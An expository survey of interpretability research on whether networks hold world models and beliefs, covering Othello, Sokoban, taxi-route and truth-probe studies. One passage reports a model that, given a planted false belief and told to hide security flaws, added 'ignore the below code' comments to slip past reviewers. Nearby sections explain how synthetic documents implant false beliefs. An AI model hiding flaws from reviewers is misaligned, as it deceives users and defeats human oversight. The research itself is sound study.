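Suppose the probe classifies square E6 as white. Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe classified E6 as black. If the network uses this representation, it should then predict the moves that would be legal with a black disc on E6. They repeated the change at several layers because later layers also use unaltered information about the game and can restore the representation of the original disc. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, note that changing a single layer also had some effect.

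The researchers tried this on 1,000 boards, counting as errors both the legal moves the network missed and the illegal moves it predicted. Measured against the altered board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the intervention and 0.12 after it. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Those boards are the harder test because the network can't have memorized responses to them during training.

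After such an intervention, the network is in much the same position as the household robot whose cup someone has moved. One of its states represents a white disc as black, and its predictions follow that state. But Othello-GPT performs only one task, so the experiment doesn't show that its representation of the board could serve any other goal.

### Mine and yours

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the nonlinear probe itself might have worked out the board from information about the moves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this worry in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They found that a linear probe can read the board if it classifies each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Changing the network's activity along these "mine" and "yours" directions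 also changes its predicted moves as expected.

The colour probes failed because they were linear. Suppose that one number in the network's activity, *m*, is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and that another, *p*, is +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when *m* × *p* is +1. A linear probe can add multiples of *m* and *p* but can't multiply them together, so it can't recover the colour. Someone who had tried only linear probes for colour might have concluded that the network had no simple representation of the board, but when a network fails a test, as when an animal does, the experimenter may have tested for the wrong thing.

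Later work has supported the basic finding. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and found that they learned similar features of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that earlier researchers had found a linear representation of the board even in single-layer networks.

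Othello-GPT makes mistakes. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during a game, to about 7% by move 58. They also describe work by Jennifer Lin and others that identified part of the mechanism, including a unit that responds to a particular capturing move and flips the trapped discs in the network's representation. Lin's group called the network a "bag of heuristics", but it could still represent the board, since many narrow rules can together keep such a representation up to date.

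### Plans in a box-pushing game

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that acts to reach a goal, whereas Othello-GPT only predicts moves. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned by reinforcement over 250 million steps, without an explicit model of what its moves would do. Its network performs three rounds of computation before each move.

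Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to answer two questions about each square:

- Will the agent step onto it later, and if so, from which direction?
- Will the agent push a box off it later, and if so, in which direction?

Each probe could use only the 32 numbers at the matching position in the network. With five possible outputs (four directions and "never"), it had 160 weights, too few to plan a route itself. These probes did far better than probes given the puzzle directly. Across the whole grid, their outputs usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, giving it 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded paths predicted its later actions more accurately.

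For the intervention, the researchers designed puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares along the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. They succeeded 98.8% of the time across 200 puzzles about the agent's own path when they altered the third layer, and 80.6% of the time across 200 puzzles about a box's path. Random patterns of similar size worked 27.8% and 4.1% of the time, respectively.

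These states guide action, but they are more like intentions than beliefs, because the agent makes the altered plan come true. But a working plan depends on information about what moves do. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found some of this information in another Sokoban network. The network's connections encode how each move changes a position, and they extend a path forwards from a box and backwards from a target. If the path hits an obstacle, negative signals travel back along it and erase the last few steps, which lets another path develop. The information in these connections is part of a world model, though the network has no separate component for such a model.

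### Credences about a hidden process

The moves in a game of Othello determine the board exactly, so there is no uncertainty about it. In many other situations, the best an agent can do is hold the right credences.

Suppose a hidden switch is up or down, and a lamp flashes red or green. The lamp flashes red with probability 0.8 if the switch is up and 0.2 if it is down. After each flash, there is a 10% chance that the switch changes position. An observer who sees only the flashes starts with a credence of 0.5 that the switch is up, then sees a red flash. The ideal update has three steps:

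1. Multiply each credence by the probability of a red flash. This gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for up and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for down.
2. Divide by the total, 0.5, to get credences of 0.8 and 0.2.
3. Allow for the switch changing position. The credence that it is now up is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

If the next flash is green, the same steps reduce the credence to 0.43. If the green flash had come before the red one, the credence would have ended at 0.57. So the observer can't simply count flashes, because recent ones matter more.

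Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, combine the three steps in one formula:

η′ = ηT / (sum of the entries of ηT)

Here η is the row of old credences, (0.5, 0.5), and η′ is the row of new ones. Each entry of the matrix T is the probability that the lamp flashes red and the switch ends in a given position, given where it started. For a switch that is up and stays up, this is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Multiplying η by T gives (0.37, 0.13), and dividing by the sum, 0.5, gives η′ = (0.74, 0.26).

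Shai and colleagues trained a network to predict the symbols produced by a process with three hidden states. The network saw only the symbols. An ideal observer's credences in the three states add up to 1, so they can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and for this process the points form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear formula to convert the network's 64 activity numbers into these credences. The formula reproduced the fractal, including on data not used to fit it. When the researchers shuffled the credences among the sequences and fitted the formula again, it placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

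Researchers used a second process to test whether the network represented more than it needed for its next prediction. Some of the ideal observer's states give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones for later symbols. The network's activity differed between these states. Differences in its activity matched differences in the ideal credences closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but differences in next-symbol predictions much less well (0.31). No single layer contained all of this representation. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that researchers have also found such patterns in recurrent networks, which have a different design.

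*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) gives a reason for caution. X trained small networks on processes with four hidden states, some of which were easier to infer from the symbols than others. A linear probe recovered the ideal credences well, with an R² of 0.93 in the easiest case. But it did about as well on an untrained network, and a probe that saw only the last four symbols did as well or better. The ideal credences depended mostly on recent symbols, and a network with random weights still carries information about those. Shai and colleagues' result is less open to this objection because their fractal emerged gradually during training, but they didn't test whether the network uses its representation to perform Bayesian updates.

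To test whether the trained networks used the information, X replaced the activity for one sequence with activity from another. In the easiest case, replacement activity that stood for a different hidden state changed the predictions 27 times as much as activity that stood for the same one. In the hardest case, it changed them only three times as much, and both changes were tiny.

### Legal turns without a map

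Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, describe a program that represents nothing and picks its moves at random, yet almost always moves legally. It plays a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is choosing a full column. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, the program makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. It is a clear example of an agent without beliefs, but counting illegal moves would hardly distinguish it from an expert.

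Vafa and colleagues' main experiment used directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, each giving an origin and a destination, then a series of turns. They trained one network on shortest routes, one on nearly shortest routes and one on random wandering. All three almost always chose legal turns, and a probe could identify the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time.

Two stricter tests used whole continuations of a route. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other, so the network should accept the same continuations after both. If the routes end at different intersections or have different destinations, the network should accept some continuations after one but not the other. The researchers also forced the taxi to make random detours. A network with a perfect map would score 1 on both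 tests and complete every ride.

| Training routes | Treats the same situation alike | Tells different situations apart | Valid rides when 10% of turns are detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Nearly shortest | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

The network trained on shortest routes completed 99% of its rides when there were no detours, but like the route robot, it became unreliable when something took it off its usual path. Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw a map from rides generated by the network trained on random wandering. This map included streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They then drew a map from true rides with errors added at the same rate, and it was much closer to Manhattan. They concluded that even the network trained on random wandering lacked a coherent map.

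### An accurate map and a lost driver

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the same networks and reached a different conclusion about the one trained on random wandering. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell at least 90% of the time from that network's activity that the taxi was there.

The researchers also tested whether the network used this information. They chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination but required different turns to reach it. When the taxi was at the first intersection, they altered the network's activity to represent the second. In 200 trials, the network chose the turn that would be right from the second intersection 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the intervention and 8% when they altered the activity to represent a random intersection.

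Beckmann and colleagues trace the network's mistakes to failures in tracking its current intersection. Training rides typically began nine moves from the destination, while rides in the map-drawing test typically began 32 moves away. Late in a ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens and signals for other intersections interfere with it. The network may then choose a turn that is legal only at another intersection. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal after each move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. They also examined 146 pairs of routes from the test of whether the network treats the same situation alike. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the network had represented the correct intersection at the end of both routes.

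So this network had a good model of the streets but sometimes misrepresented where it was. The first referee in the offside example was similar, since he understood his linesmen well but had been given a wrong report. An observer who sees only an illegal turn can't tell whether the network's map or its estimate of its location is wrong.

The other two networks did worse. The one trained on shortest routes reached the 90% standard for only 12.7% of intersections, and the one trained on nearly shortest routes for 17.1%. Both represent the direction of the destination, and altering that representation changes where they go. They seem to have some useful representations and many memorised habits, but no single map they could use to decide what to do after a detour.

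### Using the same information for a new task

If a network has beliefs about its world, it should be able to use them for more than one task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) by giving trained networks a little extra training on new tasks.

In one test, they took a network that predicted Othello moves and trained it further to output the whole board. Its boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed the same legal moves as the true ones. Networks of five different designs also tended to treat boards alike if the same moves were legal on them. These results may be compatible with the accurate probes of Li and colleagues, since an error rate of 1.7% per square averages about one wrong square per board. A network trained only to predict legal moves gains little from recording discs that don't affect them.

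Another network learned to predict the orbits of planets almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. Vafa and colleagues then trained it to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A program that searched for formulas to fit the network's answers found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In three of these formulas, the force didn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

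In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the design of that network. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so at the start of training, neighbouring positions were no more alike than distant ones. Even after training, it represented space poorly, and without accurate distances it couldn't compute forces. Liu and colleagues gave their own networks ordinary numerical coordinates and added noise during training. A network given a long stretch of the past orbit learned to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did, while one given only the most recent positions came to represent Newtonian forces.

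The first of these networks would fail a test for Newton's law even though it has a coherent model of orbits. Failing to find one particular world model therefore doesn't show that a network has none. The extra training also changes the network, so poor results may partly reflect what is easy to learn from a few examples, and not only what the network represented beforehand.

### Probes and interventions as evidence of belief

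A successful probe shows that a network's activity carries information about some feature of the world. This is enough to say that the network tracks the feature, but not that it has beliefs about it. The untrained networks in X's study show that a successful probe can mean very little. At a minimum, researchers need to compare the result with those from an untrained network and from a probe that is given only the input.

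An intervention can show that the network uses the information, but it also needs controls. Random changes made the Sokoban agent take the longer route in more than a quarter of the puzzles about its own path. An intervention may also push the activity into a state that never occurs naturally, and the response may then reveal little about how the network normally works. X reduced this risk by using activity from real sequences.

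Most interventions test only one use of a state, whereas a belief should combine with many goals. The taxi network trained on random wandering comes closest to showing this, because every ride specifies its own destination. Beckmann and colleagues altered the network's represented location in nearly 25,000 cases covering 4,202 intersections. For 94% of the intersections, the network chose a turn that was correct for the altered location in more than half of the cases. So the network has a state that represents where the taxi is, can be false, and combines with different destinations to guide its turns. By the definition used here, that state is a simple belief, although the network's goals are all of one kind and the destination was only one move away in these cases.

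### From toy worlds to larger systems

The most successful toy networks were trained on random behaviour, which covers a world more evenly than purposeful behaviour does. Li and colleagues also trained a version of Othello-GPT on championship games. Its lowest probe error was 9.4%, and it failed both tests that Vafa and colleagues later applied, while the version trained on random games did well on them. Most human writing is more like championship play than random moves. But there were only about 140,000 championship games, compared with 20 million random ones, so the amount of data may explain much of the difference. The amount of data can't easily explain the whole pattern in the taxi experiment, where the network trained on 31 million rides along nearly shortest routes still did badly.

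Scale is another problem. The processes in Shai and colleagues' experiments had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, while a language model may have a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens. Shai and colleagues point out that a full set of credences about a board game or ordinary language would need more dimensions than the network has, so the network could store them only in compressed form. Nobody knows in advance what the compression would leave out.

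Researchers who study language models also have to guess which features to look for, such as whether a statement is true. Those who studied the Othello network could check every guess against the actual board, but they still took about a year to find that the network represented "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

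## Experiments on the internal states of language models

Researchers can check a probe of an Othello model against the board, but they have no independent record of what a language model believes. They can check which sentences are true, so they train truth probes to distinguish the model's activity on true sentences, such as "Paris is in France," from its activity on false ones. They then treat the output as evidence of what the model believes.

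A probe that separates true sentences from false ones may be detecting something other than truth. "Paris is in France" is true, but most people also believe it and it appears in many documents. A probe that detects common opinion or likely text will do as well on such sentences as one that detects truth. Truth differs from common opinion or likely text when a sentence states a popular myth, such as the idea that people use only a tenth of their brains, or a fact that hardly anyone has written about.

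One way to find out what people believe is to pay them for accurate forecasts. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) describes a scheme in which someone who announces a credence of x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. A person whose real credence is 0.7 can expect 79 cents for saying 0.7 and only 70 cents for saying 1. The expected payment is highest when people report their real credence. A language model can't collect the money and may not want it, but researchers have full access to the network and can restart the model from the same state as often as they like.

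Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They also thought that language models did too little for anyone to infer stable beliefs from their behaviour. That is less true now that many models work as agents.

### The first truth probes

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on a language model called OPT, using 6,084 true and false sentences about six subjects, such as animals, cities and chemical elements. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes the method. The probe, a small neural network, received the model's activity at the last word of each sentence, because only the activity at that point could reflect the whole sentence. It learned to output a number near 1 for true sentences and near 0 for false ones. Azaria and Mitchell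 trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by learning facts about a particular subject. Accuracy was generally high.

Collin Burns and colleagues had published a method in 2022 that needs no labels. It uses pairs of opposite sentences, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". An agent's credences in the two should add up to 1, whatever shape the earth is. If the probe gives the sentences the values p⁺ and p⁻, its penalty for the pair is

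(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises values that don't add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything, which would incur a penalty of 0.25. The penalty is 0.16 for values of 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.0001 for values of 0.99 and 0.01. Training therefore pushes the probe towards certainty even if the model's own credence is 0.6, so at best the method shows whether that credence is above or below 0.5.

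Burns and colleagues classified sentences as true or false from models' internal states, often with more than 80% accuracy, which was slightly better than the models' own answers. This suggested that a model sometimes represents a sentence as true while calling it false. But accuracy was only 62% on GPT-J, the only model they tested with the same basic design as ChatGPT.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used a simpler probe in 2023. They took the difference between a model's average activity over true sentences and its average activity over false ones. This difference is a direction in the space of possible activity, and the probe measures how far the activity produced by a sentence lies along it. Marks and Tegmark also shifted the activity along this direction to test whether this changed the model's classification of a sentence as true or false.

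### Adding the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the first two methods on a larger model, LLaMA 30b. Because Azaria and Mitchell's lists contained few negations, they wrote negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the first six probes they tried on negated sentences did worse than guessing. They then trained new probes on all the original lists plus 550 negated sentences about companies, and tested them on negated scientific facts. Their training data included the positive version of every test sentence, but the new probes still did poorly. Across these tests on scientific facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

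A probe that was 80% accurate on the original sentences but ignored the word "not" would be only 20% accurate on their negations, because it would get the negation wrong whenever it had got the original right. The real probes did better than that, but they were clearly not detecting whether the sentences were true.

The method of Burns and colleagues had a different problem. Probes trained this way on LLaMA 30b incurred almost no penalty, but their accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. A probe can avoid the penalty without learning anything about truth, for example by giving 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it. To prevent probes from relying on "not", Levinstein and Herrmann subtracted the average difference between the two groups of sentences, as Burns and colleagues had done. Accuracy stayed low, so the probes must have found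 some other property that opposite sentences don't share, which could be whether most Westerners believe the sentence.

These failures are stronger evidence against the probes than against the model. Marks and Tegmark found that the model's internal states for true and false sentences about cities could differ along one direction when the sentences were positive and along another when they were negative. A probe trained on the positive sentences would miss the difference in the negative ones, much as the colour probes failed to detect the board state in Othello-GPT.

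Levinstein and Herrmann regard whether language models have beliefs as a largely empirical question, and they didn't conclude that models lack them. Like Millière and Buckner, they think that training a model to predict text doesn't settle what the model learns to do.

### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four criteria for deciding whether an internal state is enough like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

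Accuracy means that the state is mostly right on questions where the model ought to be right. We attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain its success, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't explain it. Researchers test accuracy on settled, obvious facts, just as someone trying to understand an unknown language would start with sentences about rain and leave monetary policy for later. A probe fails if it does little better than chance on such facts, but many probes now pass. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a classifier by Bürger and colleagues reached 94% accuracy on a test set of clear truths and falsehoods, using activity from the twelfth layer of a small model, Llama-3-8B.

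A probe with a high score may have found a property other than truth, because facts settled enough to go in the test set are usually also widely accepted and easy to look up. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, add that many test sets consist of artificial sentences, so the results may not carry over to text the model writes itself. The criterion would also reject some models that do have beliefs. For example, a model trained entirely on convincing lies might have mostly false beliefs, all of them reasonable given its evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this drawback because it is much harder to test whether a belief is reasonable than whether it is true.

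Coherence requires the readings for different sentences to fit together. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" describe the same situation, so they should get the same reading. The method should also work for combinations of sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a model's credences in the two possibilities should add up to 1. The probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested on negations failed this criterion.

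Uniformity requires that one way of reading the state works for every subject. To test this, a researcher might train a probe on the locations of cities and try it on the relative size of numbers. Uniformity fails if each subject needs its own probe, and the different directions for positive and negative sentences are weak evidence that it does fail. This criterion mainly benefits the observer. As Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge, a model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could read its beliefs on a new subject without already knowing some of them.

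The last criterion, use, is closest to the idea that a belief guides action. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. A researcher then changes the model's internal activity so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" reads as false. If the model recommends umbrellas just as before, it probably wasn't using the state the researcher changed.

It is harder to test whether a model uses a representation of truth than whether it uses one of grammar, because a belief's effect on behavior depends on the model's goal. An honest adviser and a liar both do better with true beliefs, but they say opposite things. Marks and Tegmark's intervention tests only whether their model uses the internal state to judge statements true or false, and most other interventions also test a single use.

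### Testing all four together

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four criteria to language models that write text one word at a time. They used linear probes on the residual stream, which is the running total of activity that passes from layer to layer, and on single attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones.

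Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing their activity along the probe's direction reliably changed what they did afterwards. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. Results were especially good for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard think the results support attributing beliefs to language models on some standard theories, including minimal functionalism, on which a belief is a state with the right causes and effects.

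The result for uniformity suggests that some of the earlier failures came from training probes on too narrow a range of sentences. Moderate coherence is more of a problem, because if the readings for a sentence and its negation often conflict, an observer can't say which of the two the model believes, however accurate the readings are on average.

### Implanting a false fact

Tests on well-known facts cannot easily show whether a measurement tracks what a model believes or what is true, because the model is usually right about such facts. To separate the two, researchers can try to give a model a false belief of their choosing.

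Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, did this by training models on invented documents. One of their false facts was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The procedure went as follows:

1. The researchers wrote a detailed description of a world in which the claim was true.
2. A language model listed the kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as recipes and textbooks, and thought of specific examples of each.
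3. It wrote the documents, then criticised and revised them.
4. The researchers trained a second model on about 40,000 of these documents, as though they were ordinary text.

They counted a model as believing a claim if it behaved consistently with that claim in a wide range of contexts. Their tests included multiple-choice and open-ended questions about the subject. In the strictest test, the model read descriptions of the true and false versions, then reasoned about which was more likely.

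The tests sometimes gave conflicting results. After reading documents that said gravity weakens with the cube of distance, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the cubic law to solve a physics problem. But when shown both laws, it picked the correct inverse-square law. Like what Boysen's chimpanzees had learned about pointing to sweets, the implanted claim guided behavior in one context but not in another.

Wang and colleagues trained a model on the false claim that human reviewers skip any code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code", then instructed it to hide security flaws in the code it wrote for users. The model sometimes put such comments in its code, apparently to keep reviewers from reading it. Yet it nearly always rejected the claim when asked to compare it with the truth. Stating the claim in the model's instructions also led it to add the comments, so the behaviour didn't depend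 on a lasting change to the model. An internal state can therefore serve a new goal, as a belief would, even though the model rejects the claim on reflection.

### How deep the belief goes

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured what they call belief depth, or how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They tried three ways of implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B: asserting the fact in the model's instructions, editing particular weights, and training on synthetic documents.

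The first test was whether the model applied the implanted fact where nobody had mentioned it. A model that believes ovens should be set hotter should write different code for a smart oven, and should expect a bakery to spend more on maintenance because its ovens wear out sooner. Models usually passed this test when the fact came from instructions or synthetic documents, but mostly failed when it came from editing their weights.

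In the next tests, the researchers challenged the fact in one of two ways. They told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles, or they had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Models that had only received instructions often abandoned the fact. Models trained on documents usually kept it unless it was wildly implausible, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model.

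Longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason before answering, kept its implanted facts through up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning. In one case it wrote that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. This is weaker evidence of deep belief than it looks, because the researchers also found that the model rarely reversed a conclusion, true or false, once it had reached one.

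Slocum and colleagues then applied ordinary truth probes, trained on general knowledge, to the model's activity. The probes classified most of the implanted facts as true and the real facts they had replaced as false. But this happened whether the facts came from documents or from instructions, even though the models abandoned the facts given in instructions as soon as someone challenged them. So a truth probe may detect what counts as true in the current conversation, including what is true only for a role the model is playing. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use probes to distinguish a model's beliefs from its role.

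For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. They implanted true facts as well as false ones so that the probe could not succeed just by recognising synthetic training. For facts implanted through documents, the results depended on how plausible the false fact was.

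| Kind of false fact | Example | Under challenge | Could the stricter probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Usually held | No, in every case |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Usually held | Not in three cases out of five |
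| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually held | Yes |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Yes |

Implanting a false belief worked best when it conflicted least with what the model already believed, as with events after its training data ended. The model had no information about these events, and the researchers had picked surprising real ones, so it often treated the false version as more likely even before the implanting.

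If the probe can't detect that a claim is false, Slocum and colleagues take this as a sign that the model genuinely believes it. But if the probe does detect that the claim is false, it doesn't follow that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seems to have relied partly on how normal a statement looked. It also responded to features that mark hypothetical situations. A model could represent a claim as odd and still believe it, just as a person may believe an odd fact while remembering that it came from an odd book.

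*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which repeats some of Wang and colleagues' experiments, describes language models as having a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs. That description fits the gravity model well. It fits less well when a fact survives every test, as the most plausible ones did, because a single belief would explain those results more simply than a list of tendencies.

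### Representing no view

Most truth probes can only classify a claim as true or false, with a score between 0 and 1 for doubtful cases. A score of 0.5 could mean that the model treats the claim as equally likely to be true or false, that the model has no belief about it, or that the probe failed to detect the model's belief.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added a third verdict to "true" and "false". They define a statement as true for a model if the knowledge from the model's training gives it enough support, and false if that knowledge gives enough support to its negation. If neither has enough support, as with a claim about a town that someone has just invented, the statement is "neither true nor false" for the model. They built three sets of statements with these labels and trained a linear probe to tell the three classes apart.

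A third class matters because a lack of support could itself leave a trace in the network's activity. The model would then have a state that represents having no view, which it could use to decline to answer or to look something up. A network without this state might also fail to answer correctly, but it would have no internal signal that a search was worthwhile.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used the same kind of probe on 12 models. They treated the three verdicts as belief, disbelief and suspended belief, and asked how well each belief held up alongside the other claims the model hadn't rejected. For example, a model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally but leave open that Oslo is in Sweden, which would make its belief about Oslo more fragile.

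To measure this, they paired each belief P with every other claim x that the model believed or had suspended judgement on, and probed the sentence "Given x, P". The stability of P is the share of these claims that leave its probability above a threshold, which they set at the lowest probability of any statement the probe had classed as a belief. For example, if P stays above the threshold for 176 of 200 other claims, its stability is 0.88. The typical model's average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for the uses of medicines and 0.74 for definitions of words.

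The readings were close to coherent. The probabilities for a typical pair of claims needed an adjustment of between 0.015 and 0.062, depending on the subject, to fit together. Stability also predicted behaviour. Dies and colleagues compared stable and less stable beliefs that were equally probable. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the less stable beliefs shifted more on average when someone repeatedly challenged the model.

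Differences between topics are harder to interpret. Under the rules that Dies and colleagues use, "Given x, P" counts as neither true nor false whenever x is false. Suppose P has a probability of 0.7 and an unrelated claim x has a 0.4 chance of being false. "Given x, P" is then true with a probability of only 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If the threshold is 0.45, P counts as failing to survive x. A topic with many doubtful claims will therefore tend to look unstable. Comparisons between beliefs about the same topic are less affected, because those beliefs are tested against nearly the same claims.

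A probe's probabilities may also differ from the model's own. Researchers calibrate a probe to match the labels, so that about 80% of the statements it rates at 0.8 are true. An overconfident model might be certain of all those statements, and calibrating the probe more accurately could make that overconfidence harder to detect from the probe's outputs.

### An absence of beliefs

A verdict of "neither" could mean that the model is ignorant, like the robot that doesn't know which box holds the cup, or that its training never covered the question, so the verdict doesn't show that the model has no beliefs. A three-class probe also assigns every input to one of its classes, even if the network it reads represents nothing.

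*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) proposes a way to look directly for the absence of beliefs. It assumes that a language model's beliefs, if it has any, come from a bundle of internal rules of thumb that sometimes conflict. Researchers would train several probes at once on a set of related claims and measure how far their readings are from forming one coherent set of probabilities. If every probe gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, the readings are coherent, and the model has an uncertain belief about the coin. If no set of probes comes close to coherence, the model may have no beliefs about these claims, or the probes may not have found the right rules of thumb, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

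### Why a lie detector is hard to test

Many researchers want truth probes so that they can catch a model lying. A lie detector has to compare what a model says with what it believes. To test the detector, researchers need examples of lies and honest mistakes, but they can't tell them apart without already knowing what the model believes.

Suppose a model gives 100 false answers, of which 60 are lies and 40 are mistakes. A detector that only recognises falsehoods will flag all 100. If the researchers assume that a capable model must have known each answer was false, they will give the detector a perfect score, even though it misclassified 40 mistakes as lies. The detector will also miss any case in which the model tries to mislead someone but happens to say something true.

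The usual remedy is to test on facts that the model almost certainly knows, such as the capital of France. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this leaves out the contested questions on which people most want to know what a model thinks. It also leaves out honest mistakes, so a lie detector and a falsehood detector get the same score.

Researchers can implant false facts in a model to test whether a lie detector distinguishes lies from honest mistakes. If a model really believes that cakes bake at 450°F, a good detector should flag it for saying 350°F but not for saying 450°F. But the researchers must first establish that the model believes the implanted fact, and the evidence for that comes largely from what the model does when it writes oven software or defends its answer in an argument. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*,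 argue more generally that methods for reading internal states are too fragile unless they are based on an account of behaviour.

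## Behavioural tests of language models

Friedman and Duede base much of their case on the difference between believing a claim and accepting it. They take their sense of acceptance from the philosopher Michael Bratman: to accept a claim is to treat it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. A builder pricing a job might accept that timber will cost as much as the highest estimate, because charging too little would be ruinous, while believing that it will cost less. What people accept varies with the stakes, whereas their beliefs should change only with their evidence. But both states guide action, apply to many subjects and have to be fairly coherent, so researchers might not be able to tell them apart with a probe. Friedman and Duede think researchers need to change the stakes and the evidence, and observe what the model does.

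Behavioural tests of language models have been compared to experiments on weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing electric fields. To study how these fish respond to one another, biologists had applied electrical signals to the whole body. When they later watched the fish hunt, they realised that prey produce signals over a much smaller area. Applying signals to a similarly small area revealed a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

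This is a good reason to probe models in many contexts, but not to stop probing them. Researchers could, for instance, raise the stakes of a decision and check whether the state that a truth probe reads changes along with the model's choice. Friedman and Duede allow that such work may be valuable. The same behaviour can fit several combinations of beliefs and goals, and behavioural tests may also miss deliberate misreporting. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, admit that their tests couldn't rule out such misreporting by a sophisticated agent, so anyone worried about such an agent has a reason to examine its internal states.

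### Rewording and pressure

A believer should give the same answer to a reworded question. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) describes a 2024 study that tested models' consistency by rewording questions, translating them and changing their format. The models were reasonably consistent on simple factual topics and less so on controversial ones.

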